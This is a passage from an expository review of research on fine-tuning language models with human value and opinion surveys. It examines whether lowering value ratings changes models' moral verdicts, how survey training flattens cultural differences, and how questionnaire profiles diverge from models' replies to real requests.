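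A model can match the variety of human answers and still give the wrong distribution of opinions. If a model reversed the example and gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it would have the same score as the human respondents, 0.38. Variety within a group can also return while differences between countries disappear. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) argues that survey fine-tuning erases variation across cultures.

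These results concern a model's predictions of how people will answer a survey, so they would be useful to a pollster who wants to test a questionnaire before paying for interviews. But the developer training a chatbot on Ana's answers needs evidence about how the model behaves when it isn't answering a questionnaire.

### Lowering one value at a time

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It tests whether a model trained to rate a value as unimportant also gives that value less weight when judging a quarrel.

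Nie and colleagues assembled 594 first-person statements for the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory. A typical one for achievement describes being eager to set high standards and working hard to meet them. Their printed prompt for producing the statements instructs a language model to write realistic ones about everyday actions, habits and decisions; they are not items from Schwartz's questionnaires. They combined the statements with differently worded instructions for rating them from 1 to 6 to make 16,000 examples.

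Each model then rated every statement, and its most frequent rating for each statement became the baseline. To lower security, for example, Nie and colleagues changed the target for every security statement to 1 and kept the baseline rating as the target for all others. For each value, they trained an adapter on each of three models of similar size, Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, these adapters would add about 2.1 million weights, or 12.5 per cent of the original number, compared with 0.4 per cent for the small adapter described earlier. As a control, they trained another adapter on the same prompts with all the baseline ratings unchanged. Any difference between the two adapters should therefore come from the lowered ratings rather than from practice at filling in surveys.

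On statements held back from training, the average rating of the lowered value fell by 2.26 points in Falcon, 2.39 in Llama and 2.57 in Qwen. Ratings of the other values changed by an average of 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18 points, respectively. For most values, the models generalized beyond the training sentences. Hedonism was an exception, as its rating fell by only 0.58 points in Llama, 0.30 in Qwen and not at all in Falcon.

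### Verdicts on other people's quarrels

For a test outside the survey, Nie and colleagues used posts from AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most at stake and the verdicts that people strongly or weakly committed to that value would give. Two people checked 290 of these labels and mostly found them reasonable, giving average scores of 4.10 out of 5 for the choice of value and 4.38 for the verdicts.

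One of the example posts closely resembles the loan to the sister. The writer has recently paid off her own debts and refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. According to the label, someone who cares about security would say she did nothing wrong, and someone who cares little about it would blame her. Lowering the importance placed on security should therefore make blame more likely.

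Nie and colleagues compared the value-lowering adapter with the control by computing the probabilities of three verdicts (at fault, not at fault, neutral), rather than by having the models write replies. Their measure, "probability gain", is the change in the probability of the verdict expected from weak commitment, minus the change for the verdict expected from strong commitment, plus half the change for the remaining verdict. If "not at fault" falls from 60 to 50 per cent in the example and "at fault" rises from 20 to 30 per cent, the gain is 10 − (−10) = 20, although only ten points of probability have moved.

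| Value lowered | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.51 | 25.62 | 8.72 |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.66 | 19.21 | 39.58 |
| Power | 243 | −0.87 | 7.43 | 5.35 |
| Security | 500 | 10.64 | 12.35 | 60.66 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.58 | −2.39 | −3.04 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.48 | 9.04 | 13.98 |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.62 | 8.17 | 14.55 |
| Weighted average (%) | 2,838 | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |

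Five of the seven values tested moved in the expected direction in all three models, by more than chance would explain. Stimulation, hedonism and tradition had too few posts for a useful test. The overall pattern was much the same when the third verdict was given no credit in the calculation. This is clearly transfer, because judging a page about family conflict is very different from giving a rating from 1 to 6.

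The effects are smaller than they may appear from the percentages. If all the probability moved directly from one verdict to its opposite, the averages would correspond to about 2.5 points in Falcon, 5 in Llama and 9 in Qwen. More than half of Qwen's average comes from one value, security. Without it, Qwen's average would be about 9.5, slightly below Llama's 10.2, so Qwen's apparent lead over Llama depends on one unusually strong result.

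Nie and colleagues compared survey training with two other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one marked as better than the other. In this study, each pair contained a statement and an opposite one written by a language model. DPO's average gains were 1.13 for Falcon, −3.59 for Llama and 0.29 for Qwen. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its weights. Its average gains were between −0.75 and 1.18.

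Survey training was clearly the most effective of the three methods in this experiment. That doesn't show that ratings are better than preference data in general, because nobody had judged replies to a user's request here. Survey training also kept the other nine values at their baseline, while DPO trained the model to prefer statements that endorsed them.

### The failure of conformity

As the table shows, the conformity training lowered ratings of new conformity statements by 3.13 points in Qwen, 2.32 in Falcon and 1.88 in Llama. By the survey answers alone, Qwen's conformity adapter would count as one of the most successful. But all three models' Reddit verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction.

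Nie and colleagues suspected that the negative gains for conformity came from the wording of the statements. Of the conformity statements, 74.5 per cent contained words of restraint such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and only 20 per cent contained words of action such as "choose" or "improve". They had GPT-4o rewrite the statements as things a person actively does, keeping the value the same, and retrained the models. The gains rose from −3.58 to 3.55 in Falcon, from −2.39 to 2.81 in Llama and from −3.04 to 2.03 in Qwen.

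They also tested the reverse, rewriting the statements for three successful values to be more static. For example, a sentence about setting one's own goals became one about such goals being important. Transfer fell for every value and model. In Llama, the gain for benevolence fell from 9.04 to 1.32, and in Qwen, the gain for universalism fell from 14.55 to −11.76.

Each pair of runs used the same value and target rating, and only the sentences in the prompts differed. The effect of training on a survey rating therefore depends on the wording as well as the number. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train on existing surveys, because researchers chose their wording to suit respondents. The Schwartz Value Survey uses abstract terms, so it seems closer to the static sentences that transferred poorly. The experiment did not include training on those items, so how well they would transfer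 is unknown.

### Raising values and playing games

Developers will more often want to strengthen a value such as benevolence than to suppress it. Nie and colleagues tried to strengthen values by changing the target ratings to 6. Across all ten values, the average effect in the intended direction was 0.61 in Falcon, 3.61 in Llama and 2.11 in Qwen, compared with 5.02, 10.54 and 18.33 for lowering the ratings. For benevolence, the effect of raising the ratings was 1.40, 5.31 and 0.73. Raising security moved the verdicts the wrong way in Falcon and Qwen.

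They think part of the reason is that the models already rated most values highly, which left little room on the scale. This would make ratings less useful for alignment in particular. If a model already gives benevolence a 5 before training, training it on a human respondent's 5 corrects nothing, even if the model and the respondent would treat a sister in debt very differently.

The last test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which a player chooses from a numbered list of actions. Models are prompted to complete set achievements and collect as many points as possible, and the benchmark also records harmful acts and attempts to gain power. After the models were trained to lower achievement, the game score fell in all three, by 7.30 in Qwen, 3.08 in Llama and 9.55 in Falcon. The violation total also fell, though by only 0.54 in Llama.

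Lowering power had no consistent effect. Qwen's game score rose by 6.64 while the other two models' scores fell, and Llama's power-seeking measure rose by 5.45. Nie and colleagues point out that their power statements mostly concern legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, whereas the games measure power-seeking and the harm that comes with it.

The result on achievement has another possible explanation. In the games, the model answers with a single whole number, as it did in the survey. Training had taught it to answer "1" to texts about achievement, and the game prompt mentions achievements often. The model may therefore have chosen the action numbered 1 more often, which would make it less likely to win. Counting which numbers each model chose would test this. The explanation does not apply to the Reddit verdicts, because they are words.

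### What the experiment does and does not settle

These results weaken the argument that a training example teaches a model only what separates the desired answer from the alternatives. Training on ratings changed the models' verdicts on stories they had never seen, even though no training example contained a verdict. The training did little harm to general ability, with average MMLU accuracy falling by 1.3 to 2.3 points. These results are the best available evidence that survey training transfers, and they show that it can change more than survey answers.

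The first version of the work, *Survey-to-Behavior* (2025), covered twenty values and described substantial shifts in behaviour. The current version makes more modest claims and stresses that transfer depends strongly on the model, the value and the wording.

None of the ratings came from human respondents. The models supplied the baseline, and the researchers set the changed values to 1 or 6. The experiment therefore shows that an experimenter can use ratings to change a model's behavior, but not that training on the ratings of a person or population makes a model act as they would. To test this, a developer could train one model on Ana's ratings and another on those of Ben, who has the same profile but uses lower numbers. The developer could then ask Ana and Ben to judge a few hundred posts and compare each person's verdicts with those of both models.

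In the loan example, security could count for or against lending the money, but GPT-4o's label for the Reddit post counts only the writer's own security. A positive gain means that the trained model also linked security with refusing. Human checkers found most such labels reasonable, but a label can be reasonable even if a respondent who values security would have lent the money.

The fixed answers are also limited because they cover only the verdict. A kind reply and a contemptuous one can both give the verdict "not at fault", and someone who asked for help with a message would still need the message. Nie and colleagues list open-ended advice, dialogue and longer writing as tests for later work.

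Other researchers have begun to bring survey training closer to conversation. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) has a language model rewrite survey questions as short messages that a user might send to a chatbot, without showing the answer options. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, keep the questionnaire and add dialogue. They train models to express chosen levels of the Big Five, five broad personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, by minimising

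total loss = a × (loss on dialogue replies) + b × (loss on survey answers)

where a and b set the weight of each part. They calculate the survey answers from the personality they want, so again no respondent is involved. Their reason for adding them is that dialogue alone conveyed the intended levels only weakly.

Cho and colleagues tested their method, FATE-5, in open dialogue. Two copies of a model with different personalities talked for ten turns, and other language models judged which copy had more of a given trait. The judges were right in 73 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 70 to 79 per cent for a rival method that used the same dialogues without survey answers. FATE-5's conversations sounded more natural, but it had a second stage of training for that purpose. The survey answers may well have helped, but this comparison of whole methods cannot show how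 much.

### What happens to the other values

Training that changes the intended value may also change others. When Nie and colleagues used training to lower Llama's rating of security, its ratings of the other nine values moved by 0.89 points on average, even though the training set included the original ratings of those values as targets. This average doesn't show which values moved or whether they moved together.

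Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, propose a way to measure how values change together after an intervention. They generate 29,568 combinations of a social situation, a value and an action that expresses or violates the value. A model rates each action on a five-point scale before and after the intervention, which gives a change for every value in every situation. They correlate these changes across situations for each pair of values.

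The correlation between changes in two values can show a link that the average change misses. Suppose an intervention lowers power, while achievement falls in half the situations and rises by the same amount in the rest. Achievement is unchanged on average. But if it falls in the situations where power falls most, the two values are linked, and the developer cannot freely adjust one without affecting the other. Chen and Shen call the strength of these links the tax. For the whole set of values, they calculate it as the square root of the sum of all squared correlations, divided by the square root of the number of values.

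Chen and Shen applied this to four models, using examples in the prompt to strengthen security or to weaken power, hedonism or stimulation. Other values changed unevenly, and conformity, tradition and security were often the most strongly tied to the rest. These three are adjacent on Schwartz's circle, which Chen and Shen take as a sign that the models' values are organised somewhat like people's. Values with stronger ties were also more likely to shift towards extreme judgements.

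Scores for the whole system were all between 0.09 and 0.15, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02, so many of the differences between models are within the noise. Scores this small also imply that the formula leaves out each value's perfect correlation with itself. In that case, they correspond to a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05 between two values. Some pairs were much more strongly correlated, but the values as a whole did not vary together.

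Chen and Shen also fine-tuned one model, Qwen3 4B, to weaken the value "power", and saved it at six points during training. Training on single desired answers, the method Nie and colleagues used, produced a gain of at most 0.029, which had fallen to −0.008 by the end. DPO reached a gain of 0.125, but its tax rose from 0.122 at the first save to 0.158 at the last. Chen and Shen write that the first method had the higher gain, but their figures show the reverse. DPO was the weaker method in Nie and colleagues' experiment, so the better choice probably depends on the model and the examples.

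The links between values are a practical problem for the developer with Ana's ratings, because her profile consists entirely of differences between values. Lowering the model's rating of power by a point brings the model closer to her profile only if its ratings of benevolence and security stay the same. After each change, the developer would have to measure all ten values again, both on the questionnaire and in situations, since the conformity results show that the two measurements can differ.

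## Country averages and the loss of cultural differences

Developers who use the World Values Survey usually want a model that suits a particular country, so they reduce the answers of a thousand or more respondents to one typical answer per question. This discards the differences among those respondents before training starts.

### What a national average hides

WVS respondents rate how important God is in their lives, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) chose this question for their three-country study, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, because the answers differed more between countries than those to the other questions they considered. The average is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. The standard deviations, which measure the spread of opinion within each country, are about 2.5, 3.3 and 3.4.

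The two kinds of spread are comparable as variances, or average squared distances from a mean. Giving each country equal weight, the overall mean is 5.3, and

variance between countries = [(2.8 − 5.3)² + (6.4 − 5.3)² + (6.7 − 5.3)²] / 3 ≈ 3.1

variance within countries ≈ (2.5² + 3.3² + 3.4²) / 3 ≈ 9.6

Only about a quarter of the total variance lies between countries, even though national differences on this question are unusually large. The American average describes few Americans, since 39 per cent of US respondents answered 10 and a smaller cluster answered 1.

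Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used the Schwartz Value Survey in 67 countries, the Portrait Values Questionnaire in 19 and the World Values Survey in 62, with more than 40,000 people in each dataset. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and they take this as evidence against strong claims about the influence of culture.

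If two countries largely agree, models trained on their averages should answer many questions similarly, so that similarity doesn't necessarily show that survey training makes cultures look alike. Averaging loses more of the differences within each country, because it replaces people's conflicting views with a single set of views that may match no one's.

### Whether the averages are comparable

The national differences that remain may also be distorted, because people may rate themselves by comparison with those around them. Suppose a woman in Japan rates how readily she puts her family's wishes before her own. If most people around her do the same, she may consider herself ordinary and choose the middle of the scale. An American who does so less readily may choose the same number or a higher one if the people around her hardly do it at all.

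People rate themselves by comparison with those around them, which can hide differences between cultures. Heine, Lehman and colleagues call this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*. Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but ratings on trait and attitude scales did not show this. The expected differences grew when Heine and colleagues changed the group people compared themselves with. People from different cultural backgrounds living in one country also differed more than people living in different countries, as one would expect if people in the same country share a standard of comparison.

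Studies of personality give similar evidence. In *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?*, behavioural and demographic signs of conscientiousness correlated strongly with nations' reputations for it, but not with people's ratings of themselves. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) attributes part of the difference between American and Japanese ratings to "halo bias", the Americans' tendency to rate themselves favourably. With this bias corrected, the Japanese scored higher on conscientiousness. Values may behave differently from personality traits, and the reference group effect is itself disputed. *What’s wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* calls it an "alleged" challenge that researchers have discussed widely but examined little, and tests its premise on data from the WVS and another international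 survey.

Subtracting each respondent's average rating from their answers, as Schwartz recommends, corrects for people who rate everything highly, but not for a whole country using a stricter standard for one value, such as duty to family.

Political scientists also disagree about indexes that combine several WVS questions. Critics test for measurement invariance, meaning that the questions relate to one another, and to the index, in the same way in every country. They argue that where an index fails this test, equal scores may not mean equal values. Defenders reply that an index can fail even when people in every country understand the questions the same way. If nearly everyone in a country picks the top option, for example, the answers have little room to vary together. Defenders prefer to judge an index by whether it predicts facts outside the survey, such as how a country is governed.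 Developers who train on separate questions still face the problem that equal answers may not mean equal values, and they cannot use this test to check because it requires several questions.

### Fifty questions and nine cultures

Li and colleagues based their 2024 method, CultureLLM, on 50 WVS questions from seven topics, including security, migration, religion and science. They treated each language as a culture and took the average answer as correct. For Arabic they averaged answers from Jordan and Iraq, and for Spanish, answers from Mexico and Argentina.

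Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions and used a second program to discard rewordings whose meaning seemed too far from the original. They kept five rewordings of each question and made two variants of each rewording by swapping in synonyms, which gave 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 new questions per culture. Fine-tuning cost about $6 per culture. They also trained a joint model on all nine sets of answers, with the culture named in the prompt.

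The rewording increased the number of questions, but there were still only 50 answers per culture. The rewording also introduced errors. One version that passed the filter changed a question about making one's parents proud into one about bringing them "vanity". Li and colleagues nevertheless report that a study with 50 people found the rewordings equivalent to the originals.

Li and colleagues tested the models on 68,607 texts in nine languages, mostly by asking whether a text was, for example, offensive, hateful or biased. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the offensive texts and raises few false alarms. The fine-tuned models beat GPT-3.5, the model they were made from, by 8.1 per cent on average. That is a strikingly large gain for fine-tuning that cost $6, but it could have come either from Korean opinions helping with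 Korean texts or from practice at answering short questions. Finding out which requires testing the Korean model on Turkish texts as well.

### Testing every adapter on every culture

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues ran that test in *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025). They followed the CultureLLM method, added Greek as a tenth culture, and trained a separate adapter for each culture on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. For Llama, they used both the base model and a version that its developer had further trained to follow instructions.

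Adilazuarda and colleagues found that survey training raised the base model's average F1 on the offensiveness texts from 23.8 to 27.2, but lowered the instruction-tuned version's from 30.0 to 28.0 (29.6 in another of their tables). They also counted invalid answers, meaning replies that were nonsensical, irrelevant or ignored the instructions. Training cut the share of invalid answers from 20.1 to 14.7 per cent in the base model, from 21.2 to 10.8 per cent in the instruction-tuned one, and from 11.8 per cent to none in Gemma. Part of the base model's gain therefore came from answering in the requested form. The instruction-tuned model gave about ten more valid answers in every hundred and still scored lower, so its valid answers had probably become worse.

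Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also changed, falling on average from 35.1 to 33.6 in the base model and from 45.4 to 42.8 in the instruction-tuned one. The base model's scores ranged from 19.7 with the Turkish adapter to 48.7 with the Bengali one. Opinions from Bangladesh cannot have taught the model the academic subjects that MMLU tests, so much of this variation presumably also reflects how well the model kept to the answer format with each adapter.

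If the adapters had learned something specific to their cultures, each should have done best on its own culture's texts. The Llama adapters showed no such pattern, and Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data tend to homogenise cultures. The choice of test may partly explain the result, because the collection that Li and colleagues assembled includes spam detection, and a nation's views on migration or God are of little use for recognising spam. Still, the result shows that the survey answers gave the adapters no dependable advantage on a task for which people had recommended this training.

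### A score that identical adapters can reach

To put a number on the missing pattern, Adilazuarda and colleagues introduced a score called C-DIST, for cultural distinctiveness:

C-DIST = average over all cultures of (F1 of the culture's own adapter ÷ F1 of the best adapter on that culture's texts)

The score is 1.0 if every adapter is the best on its home texts. Three invented cases, each with two cultures, show other possible outcomes. For comparison, the last column gives the home adapter's F1 minus the other adapter's F1 on the same texts, averaged over the two cultures.

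| Case | Korean adapter on Korean / Turkish texts | Turkish adapter on Korean / Turkish texts | C-DIST | Home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adapter specialises | 40 / 20 | 20 / 40 | (40/40 + 40/40) / 2 = 1.0 | 20 |
| The adapters are identical | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | (30/30 + 30/30) / 2 = 1.0 | 0 |
| The Korean adapter is better at everything | 40 / 40 | 30 / 30 | (40/40 + 30/40) / 2 = 0.875 | 0 |

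Perfectly specialised adapters and perfectly identical ones both score 1.0 on C-DIST, so a high score does not prove that a model has preserved cultural differences. Qwen scored 0.92 after training on the survey alone, which could mean that its adapters specialised or that they hardly changed a capable model and so performed alike.

Low C-DIST scores are ambiguous too. Adilazuarda and colleagues interpret them as interference between cultures or homogenisation, but adapters that had become the same would score close to 1.0. Llama's 0.76 shows that its adapters performed differently and that the home adapter was often not the best one. Some adapters may have been better at the task in general, as in the third case. Publishing the average home advantage beside C-DIST would distinguish between these explanations.

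### Where added narratives help

Adilazuarda and colleagues also trained adapters on Wikipedia articles about each culture and on NormAd, a collection of short everyday situations that illustrate a country's norms. The table shows C-DIST followed by F1 on the offensiveness texts. All three models are instruction-tuned.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 0.76 / 29.6 | 0.81 / 39.2 | 0.92 / 48.1 |
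| NormAd | 0.85 / 38.4 | 0.79 / 37.1 | 0.91 / 48.3 |
| WVS + Wikipedia | 0.78 / 31.2 | 0.80 / 37.3 | 0.90 / 46.0 |
| WVS + NormAd | 0.89 / 40.9 | 0.83 / 40.0 | 0.94 / 47.7 |
| WVS + Wikipedia + NormAd | 0.76 / 38.2 | 0.73 / 37.9 | 0.86 / 44.1 |

Adding NormAd to the survey raised C-DIST in all three models, though only by 0.02 in Gemma and Qwen. It raised F1 by 11 points in Llama and by less than one in Gemma, and slightly lowered it in Qwen. NormAd alone produced most of Llama's improvement, so the situations in NormAd seem to have contributed more to it than the survey answers did.

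The case for Wikipedia is weaker. Adding it to the survey lowered both measures in Gemma and Qwen, although the paper's summary reports consistent gains in distinctiveness from both kinds of narrative. More cultural material evidently does not necessarily raise C-DIST, since combining all three sources gave Gemma and Qwen their lowest C-DIST of any mixture and left Llama's the same as with the survey alone.

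On MMLU, training on all three sources combined gave the highest scores for Llama (52.6) and Gemma (64.9), while training on NormAd alone reduced their scores to 19.6 and 8.1. Adilazuarda and colleagues think that models trained only on NormAd followed instructions less well. If so, the survey may have contributed to the mixture as much through its format, a fixed question with a short answer, as through the respondents' beliefs.

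### Higher alignment with less variety

Offensiveness is an indirect test of values. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) used the survey itself and measured how varied a model's answers were before and after fine-tuning. Six models of four to nine billion parameters answered 31 WVS questions in the role of 80 real respondents from each of 14 countries. The prompts gave each respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on answers from 20 respondents per country, kept separate from the test data, and repeated the questions.

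They compared answers in pairs. On an ordered scale, the similarity of two answers is

1 − (distance between the answers ÷ largest possible distance)

and on an unordered one it is 1 for the same answer and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and that of the person it was imitating. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Zhang and colleagues multiply both by 100.

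Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity fell from 17.5–31.2 to 0.5–10.6, compared with 37.9 for the human respondents. The number of different options a model used on a question fell from 2.1–2.7 to 1.1–1.7, while people used 3.6. Leaving Americans and Australians out of the training data did not prevent these declines. The models also became less accurate for some people as average alignment improved. For one Nigerian respondent, a Qwen model's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

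One of the questions asks how far people trust those of another nationality. Most people (54 per cent) chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. The way Zhang and colleagues measure alignment makes uniform answers like this profitable. Suppose that 4, 54, 27 and 15 per cent of people choose the four answers from complete trust to none, which is close to the human figures, and that the model cannot tell who holds which opinion:

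| What the model does | Expected alignment |
|---|---|
| Always answers "trust somewhat" | 80 |
| Always answers "do not trust very much" | 74 |
| Gives each answer as often as people do | 73 |

A model that perfectly reproduced the distribution of human answers would score lowest of the three. This kind of alignment score measures how well a model predicts each person's answers, and a model can do that well by giving everyone a safe answer.

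The diversity measure also has a weakness, because it counts ordinary disagreement between individuals as well as cultural differences. Two people drawn at random from a single population would differ by 27 points on average on the same question, so a world without national differences could still score 27. Part of the human score of 37.9 is therefore ordinary disagreement, and the fall after training does not show how much cultural difference the models lost. The distinction hardly matters for Gemma, which scored 0.5, because it gives almost every respondent the same answer.

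Zhang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a narrow part of the network, though they do not claim to have proved it. In most settings, fewer than a tenth of the units that were most active before training were still among the most active afterwards. Skobelev and colleagues, by contrast, found that enough survey training brought the variety of models' answers close to the human level. The findings may differ partly because of how researchers collect the answers. A model can give three options substantial probabilities and still produce the same answer every time if a program takes only the most probable one.

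### Correcting one country at another's expense

A developer might train only on the groups that a model represents worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this with the question about God. They described 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, had each model answer 100 times for every group, and measured the Wasserstein distance from the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages before training were:

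| Model and its origin | Chinese groups | Slovak groups | American groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B, Poland | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3 12B, United States | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 4B, China | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

Poland did not take part in the survey's seventh wave, so Slovakia stands in for it. None of the models was closest to its home population, and the Chinese model was furthest from the Chinese. It mostly answered 7 or 8 for Chinese respondents, 52 per cent of whom had answered 1.

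The five groups on which Bielik did worst were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained an adapter on those groups' most common answers to 236 other WVS questions, none of them about religion. The average distance on the question about God then fell by 16.8 per cent, and all five groups improved. The training, which took under 15 minutes, therefore transferred from one part of the survey to another.

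The same adapter increased the distance for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, by 50.2 per cent on average, and reduced it for 20 of the 23 Slovak groups. Before training, the five worst groups were all American; afterwards, they were all older Chinese people. Averaged over the 58 groups outside the training data, the gains and losses largely cancelled out and the change was not statistically significant, so checking only that average would have missed the harm to the Chinese groups.

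Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that the adapter pushed answers towards higher numbers for everybody, which suited religious countries but misrepresented a secular one. It is less clear whether the adapter had learned anything about Americans or only to use the upper part of a scale more often. Training a second adapter on the same questions with their scales reversed would help to distinguish the two. The method failed with Qwen, where training on five Chinese groups made the fit worse for four of them and better for most American groups. These results come from one question and three countries, but they show how a correction for one population can introduce errors about another.

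### Naming a country in the prompt

Developers can also name a country in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches across 18 countries, scoring models against the majority answer to each WVS question. Llama 3 8B scored 62.3 with no country in the prompt and 66.2 with one. Fine-tuning raised this to 68.0, so the prompt alone achieved about two thirds of the total gain. For fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues had the model answer new questions with and without a country in the prompt, then trained it on the answers that changed, using no answers from human respondents.

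The wording of such prompts makes a large difference. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four larger models 101 WVS questions for 13 combinations of country and language. The table shows how far each prompt moved a model's answers towards those of the country's respondents, compared with its answers to the plain English question. Distances are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative number in the table means the answers moved away.

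| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how someone from there would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

For GPT-5.4, the best prompt reduced the distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini improved by a similar amount, but its result covers only 79 per cent of the questions because it often declined to answer. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because a single answer can never match a divided population. The 21,008 recorded answers work out to one for each question, country, prompt and model. On the question about trusting foreigners, even the best single answer would be 0.20 away from the figures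 used above.

The gains were largest on religion and small or negative on trust in institutions. When predicting answers, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in their institutions and failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents report. All four models improved little or got worse on Britain, Canada and the United States, where the plain answers needed only small and selective changes. The models seem to predict a country's well-known differences much better than its other differences.

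In all four models, having users mention where they are from helped less than asking for a prediction, though the difference was negligible in Claude. Of the prompts, the one that mentions where the user is from most resembles ordinary chatbot use. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should help more. A woman in Jordan who asks how to refuse her sister a loan is not asking for the average Jordanian opinion, and she may not share it.

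## Why a model's survey answers differ from its replies in conversation

A model gets a better score when its survey answers more closely match those of Jordanians, but a woman who asks it how to refuse a loan sees only its reply. The better score is evidence of better advice only if the model's survey answers and replies change together. They did not change together in the conformity training by Nie and colleagues.

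Researchers can look for such a gap without training anything. They measure a model's values once with a questionnaire and once from how it handles users' requests, then compare the two profiles.

### Ratings and replies from the same model

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* for eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered the 40-portrait and 21-portrait versions of the PVQ and two questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits, one with 44 items and one with 10. The researchers listed the answer options in both high-to-low and low-to-high order and averaged the ratings.

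Value Portrait, the dataset used to measure replies, contains 104 real requests with five candidate replies each. Some requests come from people's conversations with chatbots and others from Reddit or Dear Abby, an American advice column. A group of 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking, giving about 46 ratings per reply. They also completed the 21-portrait PVQ and the short personality questionnaire. A reply was tagged with a value, such as benevolence, if people's scores for that value had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their similarity ratings for the reply. The dataset has 286 value tags, spread over 221 of the 520 replies.

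The tags therefore come from people's own profiles rather than from a researcher's idea of what a benevolent reply looks like. For the loan request, this method could show whether people who value benevolence tend to prefer a reply that helps the user refuse or one that urges her to lend.

The models did not write the replies being scored. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each candidate was as the model's answer to the request, and then

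score of a value = average over requests of (average log-probability of the replies tagged with that value)

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the logarithms of its words' probabilities, so it falls as the reply gets longer. If a model gave every word a probability of 0.5, a 50-word reply would score about −35 and a 100-word reply about −69. To check whether length explained their result, Song and colleagues repeated the comparison using the average log-probability per word or word piece, and the gap between ratings and replies remained.

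They then ranked each model's values by both methods and correlated the rankings, so that 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Rankings compared | Average | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Values: 40-portrait and 21-portrait PVQ | 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| Values: replies and 40-portrait PVQ | 0.31 | −0.08 to 0.72 |
| Values: replies and 21-portrait PVQ | 0.28 | −0.11 to 0.64 |
| Traits: long and short questionnaire | 0.77 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
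| Traits: replies and long questionnaire | 0.26 | −0.50 to 0.90 |
| Traits: replies and short questionnaire | 0.11 | −0.80 to 0.90 |

On average, the questionnaires agreed with each other far better than with the replies, but the models differed considerably. The replies and the longer PVQ correlated at 0.72 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.45 for Qwen2.5 7B. For the 7B model, however, the two versions of the PVQ also correlated with each other at only 0.46. The trait correlations vary even more, partly because there are only five traits to rank.

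The gap also looks smaller on a second measure, which gives most weight to the top of the ranking. On this measure, perfect agreement would score 1 and a random order of ten values would average about 0.59. The average was 0.91 between the two versions of the PVQ and 0.81 between the replies and the longer version. The two methods therefore rank a model's leading values more similarly than the rest. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, scored 0.97 on this measure, but the rank correlation between its replies and the shorter PVQ was only 0.36.

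Power ranked higher in the replies than on the longer PVQ in all eight models, and hedonism ranked lower. Most other differences varied from model to model, so a developer cannot correct survey scores with one standard adjustment.

### Whether the two tests measure related things

Two tests can disagree because they are unrelated. Song and colleagues checked for this using the people who had rated the replies. They split the raters into five groups, used four to work out which replies went with which values, and tested the result on the fifth. People in the fifth group gave higher similarity ratings to replies that fitted their own questionnaire profiles (p = 0.001). The questionnaire therefore helps predict which replies people identify with, so it was reasonable to expect some correspondence in models too.

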